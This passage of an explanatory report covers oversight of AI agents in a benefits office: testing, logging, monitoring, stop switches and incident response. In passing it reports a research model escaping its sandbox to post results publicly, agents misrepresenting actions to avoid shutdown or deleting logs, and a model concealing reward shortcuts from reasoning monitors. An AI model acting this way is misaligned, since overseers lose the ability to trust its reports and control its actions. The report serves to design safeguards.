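The order also fits how people already delegate. *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems* (Downs) describes a UK government team's interviews with carers, advisers, teachers and others who act on someone's behalf. The team concluded that an agent should separate planning from doing, so that people can inspect, change or abandon a plan before committing to it. The interviews did not measure whether agents designed this way make fewer mistakes.

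At 400 cases a day, the agent would reach 6,000 in 15 working days, which might not include the end of a month or a change of rules, so the office should set a minimum period as well as a number of cases. The office could also start with 40 cases a day. This would expose fewer claimants to early mistakes, but the agent would need 30 working days to reach 1,200 cases.

An office should be able to reduce an agent's access more quickly than it widens it. Suppose that in its third week of drafting, the agent puts one claimant's employer in another claimant's letter, and the caseworker catches the mistake before it harms the public. The office still withdraws the drafting permission that day, and the agent returns to reading files. Once staff have found and fixed the cause, they start a new count of 1,200 cases. The six agencies suggest making some of these restrictions automatic when an agent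 behaves unexpectedly, so that staff don't have to argue about whether a busy office can accept the delay.

### Changes that restart the tests

An agent's clean record applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and data that produced it. Even if the old model version handled 6,000 cases well, a new one might fail on something the old one got right. The security agencies recommend testing throughout an agent's life, including when its tools, model or access to resources change. The office should repeat its own tests in addition to any formal security reassessment, which has separate triggers.

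| Change | What the office repeats |
|---|---|
| A new model version | Everything, including a fresh parallel run |
| New instructions for the agent | Normal, edge and hostile cases, then a fresh parallel sample |
| A new tool or a wider permission | The permission, failed-tool and hostile tests, and cases that use the new access |
| A new edition of the policy manual | Normal and edge cases under the changed rules |
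| An update to the old claims system | Failed-tool tests and every call to that system |
| A new kind of claim | A representative sample of those claims |

If the old version is no longer available while the tests run, the agent should return to the previous stage of access. After an urgent security fix, it should have only the access that the completed tests support.

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the UK government's main website, built a chatbot that answers questions from its published guidance. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how it tested each change. Each new version had to improve on at least one of six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and reliability, without getting worse on another. Automated tests compare answers with known correct ones, specialists read samples of conversations, and live monitoring flags possible problems for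 a person to review.

Repeated testing can weaken the evidence. If developers keep adjusting the agent's instructions until it passes the same 300 cases, they may have fixed only those cases. The office should keep a separate set of test cases that developers never see, and draw a new sample for each major decision.

### What UK government pilots have measured

The most ambitious British plan would let an agent act for members of the public. The UK government's August 2025 press release, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, invited AI companies to help build a prototype over six to twelve months. Agents might eventually fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments. The government promised an evaluation before each new stage and said a national rollout was possible from late 2027.

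TechForge (2026) reported on 27 January that the government had chosen Anthropic as its partner. The first version is for jobseekers. According to Anthropic, it will give career advice, help people find training, direct them to services and remember earlier conversations, and users will control what it remembers. This role is much narrower than completing applications on users' behalf. GDS staff are to work alongside Anthropic's engineers, and AISI is to help test the models.

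As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published an evaluation of this pilot. If the prototype period began with the January announcement, it could run until January 2027, so the lack of results does not mean the pilot has failed. There is not yet any public evidence of how often the agent makes mistakes or whether it helps people find work. The Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) announced another set of job-guidance tools only on 20 November.

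The measured results come from simpler systems. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two public pilots of the chatbot. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reviews a wider group of government AI projects, including tools that summarise meetings in the probation service. iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* reports on a separate trial that used AI to look for security flaws in government systems.

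| Project | Scale | Access or task | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK agent | Not yet announced | Career advice and directing people to services | No evaluation found |
| GOV.UK Chat, website pilot | 10,136 users, 23,838 questions | Published guidance only | Both pilots together: 508 attempts to trick the chatbot, all blocked |
| GOV.UK Chat, app pilot | 641 users, 2,670 questions in four weeks | Published guidance only | 73% of survey respondents found it useful |
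| Probation tools | Over 150,000 meetings | Summarising meetings | A count of use |
| Security trial | 18 departments | Finding flaws | More than 1,300 flaws found |

The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. GDS used a strict standard, and many of the answers it marked inaccurate covered only part of a question. At the same 90% rate, a benefits agent would still give inadequate answers in 40 of 400 cases, and a caseworker would have to catch them. The team also watched people use the chatbot, asked 15 of them to keep diaries, and measured an average response time of 10.7 seconds. Users wanted faster replies, which the team would not have learned from accuracy scores alone.

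The survey result is weaker evidence than it looks, because GDS analysed only 45 responses in the app pilot, about 7% of the users, and people who liked the chatbot may have been more willing to reply. The 508 blocked attempts are encouraging, but the chatbot could not open anyone's records or send letters, so a successful attack would have done far less harm than one on the benefits agent.

The counts of meetings summarised and security flaws reported show that the tools did a lot of work. To judge how well they did it, a department would also need to know how many summaries left out something important, how many reported flaws were false alarms and how many real ones the AI missed.

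GDS found that expanding even promising pilots was slow and took a lot of resources. Teams struggled to show value early on and had problems with procurement and with data that was not ready. Departments also duplicated one another's work, so the government is moving towards fewer, larger projects. Shared test cases for payslips, hostile letters and failed tools would save each benefits office from writing its own.

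Official evaluations can also arrive late. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) covers a test of an AI tool that ended in March 2025, but it came out 18 months later, on 28 September 2026. Suppliers had released several generations of models in between. A benefits office can use such an evaluation to improve its test plan, but it should base its own agent's access on recent results from the model version it intends to use.

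## Monitoring, stopping and recovering from the agent's actions

An agent that passes all its tests will still make some mistakes on live claims. To notice them, stop the agent if necessary and repair the damage, the office needs a record of what the agent did. It may have to write its own rules for that record. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed officials from German bodies, few of which had logging or oversight requirements specific to AI. Only one official named an AI governance body with formal authority.

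### What a log entry contains

The Government of Canada advises departments to log the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the types of parameter (the kinds of data the agent sent) for each tool call. Departments should also record approvals and key inputs and outputs. An investigator needs a few more fields to find out who was behind the call and what it relied on. The invented entry below records the fifteenth call in case 2217, which sends the part-time worker's letter.

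| Field | Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and case | 14 May, 14:06:31; case 2217, call 15 | The order of events |
| Agent | Benefits agent, model version 3.2, instructions version 18 | Which combination to test again |
| Person represented | Caseworker, staff number 0417 | Whose authority the agent used |
| Tool | Send the letter | What the agent tried to do |
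| Kinds of parameter | Case number, draft number, address on file | What sort of data left the office |
| Source | Policy manual, edition 41, paragraph 6.3; second payslip; third tax query | What the letter relied on |
| Decision | Held for approval, then allowed under rule 12 | Which rule let the call through |
| Approval | Staff number 0417, 14:05:58, for draft 2 | Who accepted which text |
| Result | Mail system accepted the letter, reference 88104 | Whether the action happened |

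Refused calls need entries too, because they can be an early sign of an attack.

The gateway and the policy decision point should write these log entries, because they handle the actual call. If the model wrote them, its account of what it had done could be wrong even without an attack. An agent that could edit the log could also remove evidence of its actions, as in the patching example, where the agent deleted the firewall logs on request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to quarantine any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

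A log can be unreliable even if the agent has no access to it. Dehghantanha points out that attackers may try to hide what they did, and that an insider could turn logging off. The office can number the entries so that a deletion leaves a gap, and compare its log with records that others keep. If the tax department counts 1,212 queries in a day and the office's log has 1,200, either 12 entries are missing or 12 queries bypassed the gateway.

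### How much to keep

The Canadian guide tells departments to log the actual values in a call only when oversight, security or programme integrity requires it. The Australian Government's record-keeping criterion, by contrast, extends to the prompts agents create and the inputs and outputs throughout the workflow. In benefits work, those inputs are payslips and tax records. Logging them all would create a second copy of an office's most sensitive data, where technical staff with no role in the cases might search it.

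The logs need little storage. At about one kilobyte per entry, 6,000 calls produce six megabytes a day. Saving the model's full input for each of its 6,400 daily runs, at 10,000 tokens or roughly 40 kilobytes a run, would take about 256 megabytes a day, or 64 gigabytes over 250 working days, which is still cheap to store. But most of that material would be repetition, since one claimant's payslip appears in 14 inputs. The six agencies warn that such repetitive, loosely structured material makes it harder to extract useful information from a log.

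The office could therefore keep a log and a separate sealed store. The log would hold entries like the one in the table, and monitoring staff could search it freely. The sealed store would hold one copy of each document, draft and tool result, filed under its number in the log. Staff would have to give a reason to open the sealed store, and the system would record each time they did. The store should follow the retention rules for claim files, because a claimant may appeal months later. The office must suspend deletion when a court case or an investigation begins.

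Replacing sensitive values in the log with hashes (scrambled codes) doesn't protect them well if there are few possible values and the method uses no secret key. For example, there are only a million possible amounts below $10,000, counted to the cent, so anyone who knows the method can hash them all and look for a match in the log.

### Rules, baselines and a second model

Nobody can read 6,000 log entries a day, so software has to filter them for human review. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using rules or behavioural baselines to detect anomalies and trigger alerts or pauses.

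A fixed rule might send an alert whenever a claim's status changes without an approved proposal. Rules like this cost almost nothing to run and produce few false alarms, and staff can explain every alert, but they will miss any problem that staff did not anticipate.

A behavioural baseline describes what is normal and flags departures from it. If the agent usually makes about 15 calls per case, a case with 60 deserves a look. Baselines can catch problems that nobody predicted, but they are poor at finding small ones. Suppose 100 of the 400 status proposals on a normal day would lower someone's support. Chance alone makes this number vary, with a standard deviation of

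√(400 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 8.7

An alert set at three standard deviations would go off above 126. A fault that misread every payslip would probably exceed that threshold on the first day. A fault that wrongly lowered support in four cases a day would raise the daily average only from 100 to 104, and comparison with the baseline would never reveal it. Legitimate changes, such as a new rule on earnings, can also set off alerts.

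A second model can read the entries and documents in a case and check whether they make sense together. It might detect that a letter treats the claimant's account of a telephone agreement as confirmed, which neither of the other methods would find. However, it has to read the same untrusted documents as the agent, so a hidden instruction could target both. If both use the same underlying model, they may also misread the same payslip. The agencies suggest using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

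The reviewer should see the agent's whole sequence of actions. OpenAI notes that many safety controls look at one action at a time, and gives an example of how this can fail. A research model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service, but the project's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the project's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, and posted its work publicly. Many of the steps in such an hour could look like ordinary troubleshooting on their own, but together they show a model trying to get out of its sandbox.

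### How many alerts are real

Suppose three of the benefits agent's 6,000 daily calls are bad, and a monitor detects 80% of bad calls while raising a false alarm on 1% of good ones. All of these figures are invented. The monitor then produces

0.80 × 3 + 0.01 × 5,997 ≈ 2.4 + 60 = 62.4

alerts a day. Staff see about 62 alerts, of which two or three are real, or about one in 26. If each takes ten minutes to check, the office needs more than ten staff hours a day, and it still misses about three bad calls in a five-day week. Staff who find nothing wrong in 25 alerts out of 26 are likely to start dismissing them quickly, much as the testers described earlier approved dangerous commands.

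| Change to the monitor | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 60 | 4% |
| Detects every bad call | 3.0 | 60 | 5% |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 2.4 | 6 | 29% |
| A second check keeps 90% of real alerts and 10% of false ones | 2.2 | 6 | 26% |

Catching every bad call would barely improve the list of alerts staff have to review, because nearly all the agent's calls are good. Reducing false alarms helps far more. The second check is often the easier way to reduce them, but it also discards some real alerts, so the office would miss about four bad calls a week instead of three.

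Judging whole cases can also reduce the number of alerts, if the monitor makes one judgement per case. With three bad cases among 400 and the same error rates, it would send about six alerts a day. If it instead flagged every case with at least one suspicious-looking call, and false alarms were independent, it would flag 14% of good cases (1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14). This would produce 56 false alerts a day, hardly fewer than before.

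### What developers have measured

No public figures appear to show how well monitoring works on an agent in live benefits work. The nearest evidence comes from AI developers. Anthropic's automated check, described earlier, stopped 89% of planted dangerous commands, which makes the invented 80% figure plausible for obvious cases. But a misleading sentence in a letter is much harder to recognise than a command that deletes files.

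OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitoring system. Probes check the model's internal activity for warning signs, and a second model reviews what they flag. An investigating agent then examines the case, followed by further automated investigation, before people respond. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. An office that rents a model from a supplier normally cannot see the model's internal activity, so it would have to start with its own rules and a second model as reviewer.

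The computing cost looks manageable. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the safeguards use roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity they monitor. At the invented price of $128 a day used earlier, a similar share would cost the benefits office about $26 a day. Ten hours of staff time to check the alerts would cost far more, which is another reason to reduce false alarms first.

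### The model's written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can be very useful to a monitor. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper OpenAI published in March 2025, tested how well a language model could detect cheating by a coding agent. The monitor did much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. The researchers acknowledge that the written reasoning may leave out significant parts of how a model reached its answer.

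The Australian Government requires agencies to explain an agent's decisions and suggests recording the model's reasoning as one way to do this. Agencies may prompt the model to "think step-by-step" so that there is reasoning to record. If an explanation would expose personal data, they can use an auditable record of the decision instead.

Such a record can leave out a large share of the shortcuts a model takes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on open admissions could therefore have found at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start of the run and 64% at the end.

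Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Language about shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages do not apply to models an office can buy. Cheng adds that one released model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was later found to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody could have measured this when the model was released, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

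Google's result is a reason for an office to use recorded reasoning carefully, not to stop recording it. If the benefits agent writes that it will treat a five-week payslip as four weeks because the case is overdue, staff have a lead to check. They learn much less from reasoning that shows no sign of a problem. The office should also avoid rewarding reasoning merely because it reads well, and should ask its supplier whether training penalises the model for what it writes in its reasoning.

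A claimant who appeals needs firmer evidence than the model's written reasoning. The office could give her a short decision record showing pay of $1,500, a period of 35 days, weekly earnings of $300 and the paragraph of the manual that applies. She or an auditor can check each item against its source without relying on that reasoning.

### Stopping the agent

A stop control must be outside the agent, so that nothing the agent does or writes can override it. The six agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. In the benefits office, the simplest control is a switch that makes the gateway refuse every call. The model may still produce text, but it can no longer read a file or send a letter. Any caseworker should be able to use the switch, but only the accountable manager or her delegate should be able to turn the agent back on.

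OpenAI's *Control Room* gives one of the few published figures for how quickly a stop control works. The company says it halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The figure is for OpenAI's own research systems and was not measured in a government office.

A job cancelled through OpenAI's "Control Room" system can continue for up to 35 seconds, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. A monitor sends the identifier of a suspicious job to the control system. When that job next asks to run the model, the software checks whether it still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions to avoid repeating checks. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If the control system fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default.

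The benefits agent makes 12.5 calls a minute over an eight-hour day. A 35-second delay in stopping the agent would allow about seven more calls and, on average, less than one letter. A fault that went unnoticed for two hours would allow 1,500 calls and 100 letters, so the office would gain more by noticing faults sooner than by stopping the agent faster. The false police tip went unnoticed for about two months. An alert also has to lead to action. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, mentions an alert at OpenAI that did not lead to the expected stop.

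A system that refuses everything when it fails protects the tax records, but it also stops claimants' cases. The office needs a list of the urgent ones and enough trained staff to handle them by hand. Staff should also practise using the stop switch, because the Canadian guide suggests measuring time to pause, time to fix and the number of affected cases to show that safeguards work.

### Responding to a bad action

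Suppose a faulty update to the gateway makes proposed statuses take effect before a caseworker approves them. Between four and five o'clock on Monday, 12 claims drop to a lower status. Overnight, a program in the old claims system suspends the 12 payments and prints a notice for each claimant. On Tuesday morning, the daily comparison of status changes with approvals raises an alert. Nine notices have gone out and three are still in the mail room. Nobody yet knows whether the cause is an attack, the model or an ordinary software fault.

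The duty officer turns off the agent at the gateway. She also stops the overnight program and holds the three notices, because turning off an agent does not stop actions it has already started.

The office revokes the agent's credentials by cancelling its certificate and telling the authorisation server to issue the agent no more tokens. Otherwise, an attacker who had copied a credential could keep using it after the agent stopped. Staff also change the gateway's password for the old claims system.

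To preserve evidence, staff copy the logs, the affected records, the agent's instructions and the versions of the model, gateway and rules before anyone repairs a claim. Restoring a claim's status first could overwrite the only record of what changed it. Staff can ask the agent to explain its actions, but should verify its answer before relying on it.

**Reversing changes.** Staff restore the 12 statuses and release the payments, starting with claimants whose rent is due. They change each claim separately, because restoring the whole database from Monday's backup would erase everything caseworkers had done since. Any corrections already made to these claims should be kept. Caseworkers then decide the 12 proposals properly, since some of the reductions may have been right.

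The office writes to all 12 claimants and telephones those who may be short of money. It tells them what happened, when the payment will arrive and how to claim for any costs. It also tells other departments that may have copied the wrong status. If someone's data has leaked, the office may have to report it by a legal deadline, before the repairs are finished.

For reviewing incidents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, which looks for causes both in the part that failed and in how the system's parts work together. In this incident, the faulty update was only one cause. The overnight program acted on statuses without checking for an approval, and the office compared changes with approvals only once a day. An hourly comparison would have found the problem at five o'clock, before anyone's payment stopped. Dehghantanha proposes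 time to contain as a measure of security, and nearly all of that time passed here before the alert.

Some effects of a bad action remain after the repairs.

| Effect | Can the office reverse it? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong draft or proposal | Yes | Withdraw it and keep a copy as evidence |
| A wrong status | Yes, if nobody has acted on it | Restore the earlier status and correct any copies elsewhere |
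| A missed payment | Partly | Pay it at once and cover late fees |
| A payment to the wrong person | Sometimes | Ask the bank to recall it, then try to recover it |
| A letter already sent | No | Send a correction and extend the time to appeal |
| Earnings disclosed to a neighbour | No | Warn the person and reduce the harm where possible |

The Canadian guide recommends legal reviews to identify uses where an agent would be inappropriate because nobody can fully undo its actions. For the benefits office, this supports keeping the requirement that a caseworker approve every letter before it is sent, even after a long run without failures.

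### Tracing an action to a named official

Responsibility is harder to trace when several agents share the work. In the agencies' scenario, planning, retrieval and execution agents together make a wrong payment, and fragmented logs make the cause even harder to find.

Suppose a team of agents pays a claimant three months of backdated support when the current rule allows one. An investigator can trace the error back from the payment. The execution agent's log entry shows that it paid three months on the planning agent's instruction. The planning agent took that period from the retrieval agent, whose entry cites edition 40 of the policy manual, although edition 41 was already in force. The head of benefits policy had withdrawn the old edition on time, but the IT team had not rebuilt the search index.

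The investigator can follow this trail only if all three agents use the same case number and a common log. The agencies recommend unified audit logs for every exchange between agents. If each agent kept a separate log and their clocks were a few minutes apart, the investigator might not be able to tell which message came first.

Once the office has found the cause, it still has to establish who is accountable. The Australian Government extends its rule on human accountability to multi-agent systems and suggests keeping records that link the accountable person to the agents' actions. Under the Canadian guide, the designated owner remains accountable even when an agent acts on its own within its permissions. The manager of the benefits service therefore answers to the claimant and the auditor for the wrong payment, although the IT team has to fix the index. The office needs a dated list of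 who held each role, because the manager in June may not have been in charge in March.

The caseworker who approved the payment could not reasonably have spotted the error if her approval screen did not show which edition the agents had used. The office should save what the screen showed her along with her approval, so that it does not blame her just because hers is the last name in the log. If an outside supplier runs one of the agents, the contract should also require it to hand over its part of the log.

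Schmitz and colleagues recommend designing oversight tools with non-technical public servants, in the language of their work, partly so that people can be responsible for an agent's actions. For example, a caseworker would have a fair chance of stopping a payment if warned that "this payment relies on a withdrawn edition of the manual", but not if shown an error code from the search index.
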